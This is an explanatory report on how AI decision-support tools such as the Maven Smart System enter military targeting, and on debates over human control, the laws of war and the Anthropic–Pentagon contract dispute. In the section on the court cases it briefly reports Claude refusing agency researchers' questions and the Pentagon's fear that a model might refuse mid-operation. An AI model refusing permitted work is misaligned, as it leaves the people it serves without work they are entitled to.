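# Human control of military AI in targeting and surveillance: how operators and models share judgement

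## How AI enters a decision to strike

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, deciding whether armed forces may and should attack it, and assessing the results. Computers have helped with parts of this work for decades. Since about 2017, machine-learning models have taken on more of it. They search surveillance data, mark objects that may be of military interest and present options to commanders. Large staffs used to do most of this by hand.

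An AI decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations, while a person formally decides. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. Commanders insist that people will remain in control. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a quotation from a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". How much that promise means in practice depends on where in the process the software acts and what remains for the person to do.

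### The targeting cycle and the people in it

US forces break the work into six steps:

- **Find.** A sensor or a human source picks up something that may matter.
- **Fix.** Analysts work out what it is and exactly where it is.
- **Track.** A sensor stays on it, so that its identity and position remain current.
- **Target.** Staff compare ways of acting on it, check them against legal and policy limits, estimate the harm to civilians and ask for approval.
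- **Engage.** A unit carries out the action.
- **Assess.** Analysts examine the result and feed it into the next round.

The person who approves a strike does so at the "target" step, relying on the results of the "find" and "fix" steps. If an analyst or a model mistook a clinic for a depot in those earlier steps, the request for approval will contain the same mistake.

Military manuals separate planned targeting from time-sensitive targeting. In planned (or "deliberate") targeting, staff know of the target well ahead and fit it into a schedule. For air strikes the schedule runs 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who draw on the US manuals in their work for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Staff spend 12 hours turning the commander's guidance into objectives, then about 24 hours developing and nominating targets to produce a single ranked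 list. Matching weapons and aircraft to the list overlaps with this stage and runs until 18 hours before the start. Writing the detailed orders takes another six hours. Time-sensitive targeting, which the manuals cover under "dynamic" targeting, deals with unanticipated targets that may soon move. It is faster, but only a few aircraft stand by for it.

People have little time to examine a time-sensitive target, while a planned target allows careful work but its file may be out of date by the time of the strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, for example, targets that staff planned long in advance and that suddenly rise in priority, so that a commander wants dozens of them struck within a day or two.

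In a decision to strike, an analyst interprets imagery, intercepted signals or reports and records what they show. An operator uses the decision-support system to query data and direct sensors, and accepts, corrects or rejects its outputs. A military lawyer advises on whether a proposed strike would comply with the law of armed conflict and the force's rules of engagement, but does not approve it. The approver is the commander or delegate with the authority to approve the strike, and is often not the person using the system.

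A target nomination is a proposal, from a person or a system, to consider an object or a person for attack. Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate, such as whether the building is the one described in the file and whether the same people still use it. A lawyer separately considers whether the strike would be lawful, since it can be unlawful even if the intelligence is accurate. Staff also check nominations against a no-strike list, a register of places that law or policy protects, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. The list does not identify a clinic that nobody entered, and a place's absence from the list does not make it a lawful target.

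Targeting staffs struggled to keep their records consistent before AI arrived. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staffs have mostly built the target nomination list in spreadsheets and slides, and that copies at different headquarters come to differ. They warn that these discrepancies risk harm to civilians and friendly troops. Avoiding them is a reasonable argument for better software, even if nobody wants to work faster.

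### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, published by the military news site Task & Purpose, retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman gives the example of a weapon that fires when a sensor detects movement. Older examples include the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which since the 1980s have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators switch that mode on.

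Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision-support system by six functions, none of which is choosing to use force. The system takes in data of many kinds, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares its knowledge base, and connects to other military systems.

Maven's "automate" and "interface" functions leave human approval as the only step separating it from a system that connects a sensor, a model and a weapon directly. Once a person approves, Maven passes the target information and fire orders to artillery units through the army's existing fire-control software. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* dates this link to 2023, when US forces used it in real operations from Qatar. The software transmits the order whether the approver spent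 an hour on the case or clicked out of habit.

The word "select" is also hard to apply. A model that searches thousands of images and marks forty objects has already done much of the selecting, because nobody will look as closely at what it left unmarked. If a second program then ranks the possible responses, the approver chooses from a short list produced by software that other people wrote.

Requiring a person to approve a strike still seems to matter, because that person can refuse, ask for another look or send for the lawyer, and can answer for the choice afterwards. Nobody can do this with a land mine, which, as retired Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak told Task & Purpose, cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to recall. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told the same outlet that the distinction is between AI "supporting" the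 kill chain (the sequence from detecting a target to striking it) and AI "controlling" it. That seems right as a standard, but whether AI supports or controls the kill chain in a given headquarters depends on what the approver does with the chance to refuse.

### Maven from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven began in April 2017 with a narrow aim. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that intelligence analysts at the time were spending sixteen-hour days searching drone video for small anomalies. Maven's engineers proposed that a model watch the video and alert an analyst when an object of interest appeared. Google was an early contractor. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, according to Newsmax, and the company let the contract lapse. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards, according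 to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Stanley calls the original idea "correct but insufficient". The models could find objects, but analysts still had to carry the findings between eight unconnected screens and a set of PowerPoint slides. The Maven Smart System was built to solve that problem, and it changed who the tool was for. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on the project, explained the change in a podcast interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel and intelligence officer who ran Maven day to day, wanted to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI straight to operations. The division between the two had frustrated him for years in Iraq and Afghanistan. But that division also meant that one group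 of people judged what a thing was and another decided what to do about it, and a shared screen makes it easier for the two judgements to merge.

The first army trial of Maven, by the XVIII Airborne Corps in August 2020, did not go especially well, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, but by 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. The name "Maven" now covers several things, which causes confusion. The imagery part of the project moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) in January 2023, according to the agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. "NGA Maven" is therefore an imagery analysis tool, as Breaking Defense (2025) notes, while the Maven Smart System is the platform that displays its detections alongside other information.

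Adoption of the Maven Smart System has been very fast. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, a formal acquisition programme with a settled place in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported at the time that every US combatant command was already using it. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) cites a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. NATO's version reached full operating capability on 22 June, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. In October, the US Marine Corps extended access to all its commands, including the reserves, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven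 available service-wide* (2026). The platform has also spread well beyond targeting, to uses including logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting, according to Stanley in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

A growing user base shows that soldiers find the system useful, but not that it makes fewer mistakes about people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, examined early military AI in US operations in Somalia. It found no evidence that the AI reduced harm, and it found that civilian harm rose as AI came into US targeting there. This does not show that the AI caused the rise, since the pace and rules of a campaign can also change. But the findings give some reason to doubt the common assumption that more data and faster analysis protect civilians by themselves.

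### One detection, followed through the system

Maven runs largely on classified networks, so any public description of it is pieced together from several sources. The fullest, from CSIS, draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Manson's reporting. Suppose a satellite photographs a truck parked beside a large building on the edge of a town.

The picture is one of many inputs. Central Command's installation of the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson, and unnamed people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. The platform can combine drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents on one map. Officials confirm this in general terms. Stanley, for example, testified that his teams added new sources of signals intelligence during the war with Iran and met requests for commercial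 data within 24 hours.

A computer-vision model, a program that has learned from labelled pictures to recognise kinds of object, then scans the image. If it recognises the truck, a yellow box appears around it on the operator's screen. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The blue boxes would matter a great deal for the building next to the truck, but a copy of an encyclopedia article is weak evidence for them. Stanley said at the event Defense One covered that commanders who once waited hours for a new satellite image now get it in minutes, with the detections already drawn on.

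The box labelled "truck" classifies an object only by its shape. It does not show what the truck carries, who drives it, or whether the building is a warehouse or a clinic taking a delivery. CSIS writes that human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, and that the interface makes this quick and straightforward. A quick check is fine for deciding whether the object is a truck, but the other questions need more evidence and sometimes a different sensor.

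Next, the detection becomes what the targeting cycle calls a nomination, which can take very few actions. The operator selects the detection and continues working on it in the same interface. In a demonstration posted online, Newsmax reports, a Pentagon official described how Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, Stanley said at a March 2026 presentation quoted by CSIS.

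An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could respond. The operator compares them by constraints such as time needed, distance and fuel, all of which concern the attacker's own resources. CSIS notes that the interface also includes information about civilian populations, but does not say whether that information affects the ranking.

Approval is the last step, and the one the public account covers least well. CSIS writes that once an asset has been chosen "the user can order the strike" and then watch its effects through the same sensors. In Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley describes commanders identifying a target and selecting a strike package by clicking on a screen. In both descriptions, a single person seems to go from the yellow box to the order. Neither shows the vetting, including the lawyer, the check against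 the no-strike list, and the approver, who is supposed to be someone else. These steps may happen in other software or in another room, and a demonstration may leave out parts of a real operation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco state that fire orders go out only after a human approves them, but the published demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, don't show what the approver has seen by then.

The claims in this account also differ in origin. Officials, speaking with some pride about their own programme, say that it goes from detection to action in one system. The figure of 179 sources comes from reporting, and at first so did the claim that Maven was used in the war with Iran. In April 2026 Manson told Hendrix that Central Command spoke publicly only of "a variety of AI tools", and that she had established separately that Maven was among them. By May Stanley was crediting Maven by name,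 in testimony, with helping US forces to strike thousands of targets. The list of the platform's language tools comes from the vendor. CSIS's conclusion that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" is an opinion. The evidence it cites compares how efficiently a small staff and a large one worked, not how often they were right.

### What language models added

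Computer vision shows an operator detected objects as boxes on a map. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, lets the operator ask about them in ordinary sentences, such as "Which of these vehicles were here last week?" or "What do the reports from this district have in common?" According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time, and that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and draft possible courses of action.

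Palantir documents cited by CSIS describe the tools that do this. One answers questions about documents that users upload, another provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets people who cannot program build functions on top of a language model. The documents also describe a library of disclosure policy, meant to help staff work out what they may share with allies. These product descriptions show what the company offers, but not how often or how well anyone uses it. In Palantir's best-known demonstration, from 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action. The scenario was hypothetical, and the company was still planning the capabilities it showed.

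The evidence for AI-written summaries is better, and comes from people who have seen the system. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, draws on interviews with former defence officials and contractors. One source, to whom Palantir had demonstrated Maven, said officials frequently used it to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. This use deserves more attention than it gets, because the person approving a strike may well see the brief but never the yellow box on the image. An operator who doubts a box can look at the image under it, but someone who doubts a sentence in a brief has nothing to check unless the system has kept its provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from, when, and what it was derived from.

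The evidence on ranking is less clear. The BBC's sources said that users fed imagery and other data from Maven into language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. CSIS attributes the ranking of strike assets to a "recommendation algorithm", without saying that a language model is involved. Ranking targets by importance is a judgement about the war, unlike ranking aircraft by suitability, which is a scheduling problem. No official quoted in these accounts says that a language model makes that judgement. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither figure comes with a method of measurement, so both are best read as one insider's impression.

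The models changed during 2026. Anthropic's Claude was the first to power these functions, and accounts from the spring, including Newsmax's, still name it. The Pentagon ordered its removal after a dispute with the company over limits on use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. But several people told the BBC, after the official deadline of late August, that the military had still been using Claude the week before and that it was embedded in Maven. The Pentagon then stated that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The two sides may be describing different parts of a large platform, but neither gives enough detail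 to tell.

For human control, the change of model matters more than its date. An operator who had learned over some months where one model tended to go wrong would have to learn this again for its successor. Michael said that users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them", but these remarks do not show how the new models compare in accuracy.

### Intelligence with no analyst in it

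In the uses described so far, a person handles the model's output before it reaches the commander. An analyst validates the label, or an official compiles the brief with the model's help. According to an earlier announcement, by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence products generated entirely by machine, without human editing.

Whether this happened is unconfirmed. Neither Stanley's testimony in May nor press reports of his two conference appearances in September mention such products, although he listed the platform's achievements at some length at the conferences. The closest equivalent is the imagery with detections attached that now reaches commanders in minutes, but this is much less than a finished assessment. The lack of any mention does not show that the plan failed or slipped, since a product that circulates only on classified networks could easily start without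 public notice.

If the products do exist, they move the human check to a later stage. A person would still give approval, and officials could still repeat Admiral Cooper's sentence word for word. But the approver might be the first person to examine the claim, and would have no analyst to ask about it.

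## What counts as human control

The phrase "human in the loop" is a poor guide to whether a person controls what happens. It covers a commander who approves a strike after reading a machine-written brief as well as one who does so after spending an hour on the images and consulting a lawyer. Lawyers, philosophers and diplomats have proposed stricter standards, and in 2026 a dispute over who may set them reached the American courts.

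### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a human supervisor intervenes. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and acts without any person taking part.

The vocabulary of a human "in the loop" comes from control engineering. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should now stop using this vocabulary, partly because people can draw the loop wherever they like. For example, adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, but is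 "on the loop", as a supervisor, if it is only the control of speed and distance.

When a model searches imagery and marks a truck beside a large building, a person may still have to approve the strike. A human is then in the loop if "the loop" means the decision to strike, but not if it means the search, because the model searches without anyone approving each choice. Both descriptions of the system are true, so an official can honestly give the more comforting one.

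DiNapoli also objects that the concept contains no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement. This seems to me the more serious problem.

Whether a person is in the loop or on it depends only on whether the system needs their approval before it acts. Control also depends on what the person knows, how long they have to decide, and whether they can find out more. A supervisor on the loop with ten minutes, live video and a telephone may have more control than an approver in the loop with one paragraph of text and twenty seconds.

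Focusing on the last click also overlooks the people who acted earlier, such as those who chose the training images or set the confidence level at which a model marks an object. DiNapoli calls the resulting policy habit "slap a human in it", a phrase from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price.

Whether a person is in the loop or on it still matters somewhat, because people have less chance to refuse when the system does not need their approval. But American officials have not always promised to keep people in the loop. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, who told senators in 2020 that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that decisions could keep pace with events. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that a human could be in the loop for every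 autonomous decision.

### Two standards

The U.S. Department of Defense sets its standard in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that people can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop (2023). The directive also allows operator-supervised weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves while an operator can override them. It therefore does not require a human in the loop or ban autonomous weapons.

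The sentence about judgement requires designers to make weapons that leave room for judgement. A separate provision requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the revision.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US delegation said that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and the kind of fighting. It explained that judgement requires broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. According to the think tank CNAS (2023), the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the American position at the UN, and the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons left it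 unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association complained that the Pentagon had again left the term unexplained.

Some flexibility in the level of human control is sensible, since a missile-defence crew and a staff planning next week's strikes have different needs. But the Pentagon has not published a minimum, which makes it hard to show that any arrangement falls short.

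Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Its users did not agree on what made control meaningful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to systems made up of people and machines, and set two conditions:

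- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and what its effects may be, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The "system" includes the staff and their procedures as well as the software. One way to examine tracking is to ask whether the result would change if a fact were different. Suppose the building beside the truck was a warehouse until last month and is now a clinic, and the commander intends to spare clinics. If the strike would still go ahead because no one who could act on the change knew about it, the system does not track the commander's reasons.

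In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar uses "judgment" for a person's assessment of whether an attack is lawful in its particular circumstances, and "control" for keeping a person able to act and intervene in time. A person can have control without judgment, for instance by holding a veto without knowing enough to use it. By this usage, "judgment" makes the American phrase more demanding than "control" would, though "appropriate" makes the requirement much weaker.

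### Three cases

An approver receives a one-page brief that describes a military truck beside a storage building, reports no civilians and recommends a strike. This could well meet the American standard, since the approver can weigh the strike's purpose and refuse it, and other people may have checked the intelligence. But the approver can judge the target only as the brief describes it. If the brief left out a report of patients entering the building, tracking fails, even if the approver takes the protection of clinics seriously.

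Tracing is also doubtful here. The approver understands what a strike does but may not understand how the software produced the brief, while the operator may know the software's weaknesses but have no say in the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person to have both kinds of understanding. An approver could come closer to this by reading the sources behind each sentence of the brief and questioning the analyst.

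The directive explicitly allows an arrangement in which an operator supervises an automatic defence system and has a few seconds to stop it. This is easiest to justify against incoming missiles, because people under attack could die if the operator had to approve each shot, and because speed and trajectory distinguish most targets from civilian aircraft. Even so, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

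Tracking depends on whether the facts that would justify a veto can reach the operator in those few seconds. A display might show an unexpected friendly aircraft in time, but it almost certainly would not show that a building's use had changed. Tracing could still succeed if a designer or commander understood the system's limits and accepted responsibility for using it within them, but the operator's veto would then contribute little.

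The third person is a commander who sets criteria beforehand, such as vehicles of a certain type, inside a certain area, between certain hours, and lets a system act on them. The American position can accommodate this, because the commander has decided where, when and why to use force. Tracing may even work better than for the approver with the brief, because the commander chose the criteria deliberately and can explain them, provided that the commander also understands how reliably the model recognises such vehicles.

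Tracking is the weak point. The commander's real reason was that trucks of this type were carrying ammunition. If one of them is now delivering medicine, it still meets the criteria, and the system will treat it as before. Villar makes the same complaint about autonomous weapons generally, because they carry out a general decision, made in advance, in circumstances that nobody could fully foresee. A shorter time window and a smaller area would reduce this problem but not remove it.

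Meaningful human control distinguishes these cases better than the American phrase does, but it is also vague. The theory does not specify how closely a system must track reasons, or whose reasons take priority when a commander and a lawyer disagree. An inspector would also need access to the brief, the images behind it and the record of who saw what, and armed forces keep most of this secret.

### What the law asks of an attacker

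The law of armed conflict places duties on people, whether they use a model, a map or binoculars. It does not refer to a human "in the loop". The fullest statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions also requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is not. "Feasible" means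 practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

These assessments depend heavily on context. Villar gives the example of a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities and loses protection only while doing so. An attacker therefore has to know what the person is doing now, and a model's finding that the person resembles people who fought last month does not establish that.

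Commanders may rely on other people's work, and no approver can inspect every photograph. Legally, their decisions are judged on the information reasonably available at the time. So an approver may sometimes rely on a model's label, if there are grounds to trust the model on that kind of object in those conditions. Asking the same model to confirm its label adds very little, since it may repeat its mistake.

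Better technology can make this duty more demanding. If a commander can get a new satellite image in minutes, as Stanley says Maven's users can, a second look becomes feasible in cases where it was not before. But a headquarters that sets out to strike dozens of targets in a day leaves its staff less time to check each one, and may then argue that more checking was not feasible. Protocol I has no explicit rule on how far an attacker may create its own shortage of time.

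### Which rules reach decision-support software

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", whether autonomous or semi-autonomous. A program that analyses images and recommends targets seems to fall under that exclusion, even if its recommendation leads to a strike a few minutes later.

The directive's glossary, however, counts a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it automatically identifies possible targets, brings them to an operator's attention or ranks the ones selected. Because Maven links to fire-control software, one could treat the whole chain as a single weapon system, one part of which makes recommendations. But the directive does not clearly require this reading, and DiNapoli identifies a regulatory gap around AI in target development. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes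 that no one can agree even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli cites, forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to decision support, the work that precedes the decision. Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent rule for conventional strikes.

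So far, Congress has mainly required disclosure. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision sets a level of human judgement or regulates software that only makes recommendations.

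The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It is broader than the directive, covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias (accepting a system's output when the evidence should have led them to reject it). It therefore addresses the approver with the one-page brief much more directly than the directive does. But the declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states follow it.

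States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed launching them. The conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* adds that it is still undecided whether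 any accord would bind the states that join it.

A better result in the UN talks in Geneva might still not have restricted systems like Maven. The talks' working description of an autonomous weapon, as Villar quotes it, covers systems that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A system falls outside that description if an operator approves each strike, no matter how little the operator knows.

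### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over Anthropic's Claude centred on the same boundary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began, and separates the undisputed facts from the arguments.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

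In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

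The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the government normally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

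The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the courts have reached different results under them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on the designation under Section 3252, a military procurement law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process. She also stated in her order that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, so the ruling does not give Anthropic a right to military contracts.

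On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines supply chain risk more broadly. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the act requires no malicious intent and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model would refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the act did require malicious intent.

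Part of the evidence for that fear was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) episode that the California order also covers. The CDC had been using the commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic helped it fix the problem. The judges in Washington also took a different view of the Pentagon's motive. They concluded that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

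For now, a permanent injunction blocks the Section 3252 designation, but the other designation remains in force and lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. He bases this forecast on a small number of cases, the three major ones since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

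Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. The California order lists only the two restrictions as the reason the talks failed. Michael may have been referring to earlier or commercial terms, but the difference matters because a ban on battlefield management, unlike a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, could cover much of what Maven does.

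### Does a red line at full autonomy protect anyone?

Villar argues that a red line at full autonomy protects less than it seems to. It implies that a person's authorisation is the main safeguard, but the law requires an assessment of the particular circumstances, and a decision-support system may give the operator a finished target profile without the context needed for that assessment. The operator's approval is then only "nominal input". In her view, such a system can undermine human judgement as much as an autonomous weapon does, while the presence of a person makes it look more legitimate to the public.

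She accepts software that only displays the information it has gathered, which leaves the legal assessment to the person, but she objects to systems that generate the target profiles themselves.

I think this distinction is too sharp for a platform like Maven, which does both.

An operator who receives a target nomination at a headquarters can, at least in principle, open the image it is based on, compare it with other reports and ask for more. Whether the operator sees this context therefore depends on the time and access available and on the habits of the particular headquarters, none of which Villar measures. Her argument is strongest for an approver who sees only the brief. It does not depend on her claim that armed forces adopted decision support to win public acceptance, since the amount of data their analysts faced gave them an obvious practical reason to adopt it.

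The Pentagon replies that people already make the decisions; Fox News reported that the military said this about its use of AI in the war with Iran. The Pentagon also argues that the law already limits what those people may do, so a supplier should not add its own limits. After the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the ban on Anthropic, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. Joel Thayer objects to a supplier's "private veto over lawful operations" in America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, and wants those most accountable to the American people to set the terms of war.

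This argument is strong on the question of authority. Voters cannot remove the head of a software company, and an army would struggle to plan around limits that differ between suppliers. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify targets, also applies in full to a strike that software recommended.

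But the reply does not address Villar's objection, which concerns what the person with authority knows. An approver can have undisputed authority, act in good faith and still approve a missile strike on a clinic because it was listed as a warehouse in the brief. The law requires feasible verification but does not specify how much time or which images that takes, and the directive that might have supplied this detail for American forces mostly excludes decision-support software.

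Anthropic's position has a similar gap. If Claude is too unreliable to choose a target alone, it may also make mistakes when it summarises intelligence about a target. Permitting the summary while forbidding the autonomous strike makes sense only if a person is likely to catch those mistakes, and to catch them the person needs evidence that did not come from the model.

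## Directing sensors to resolve doubt

An operator who doubts a model's label can resolve the doubt mainly through sensor tasking. This means directing a satellite, drone or other collector to make an observation that could answer a question. A new image gives the operator evidence that does not depend on how the model interpreted an older one.

### From a doubt to an observation

In the earlier example, an old record lists the building beside the truck as a military store, and the operator is not sure this is still true.

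The first step is to state a question that an observation could answer. "Is anyone using this building as a school this month?" is much better than "Is this building suspicious?", which is too vague. American staffs call a commander's broad question a priority intelligence requirement, and the particular facts that help to answer it essential elements of information. Nelson (2024), in *Are Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs) the Missing Component in Cognitive Warfare?*, describes Sphinx, an Air Force tool that guides operators in breaking the broad question down into things they could detect.

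Next, before the image arrives, the operator names the observation that would change the answer. For a school, this might be a painted playground, a new wall between the building and a neighbouring barracks, or children at the gate in the morning. The operator does this first because people can make almost any picture fit a label afterwards. For example, a truck at the gate could be supplying a depot or making a delivery to a school.

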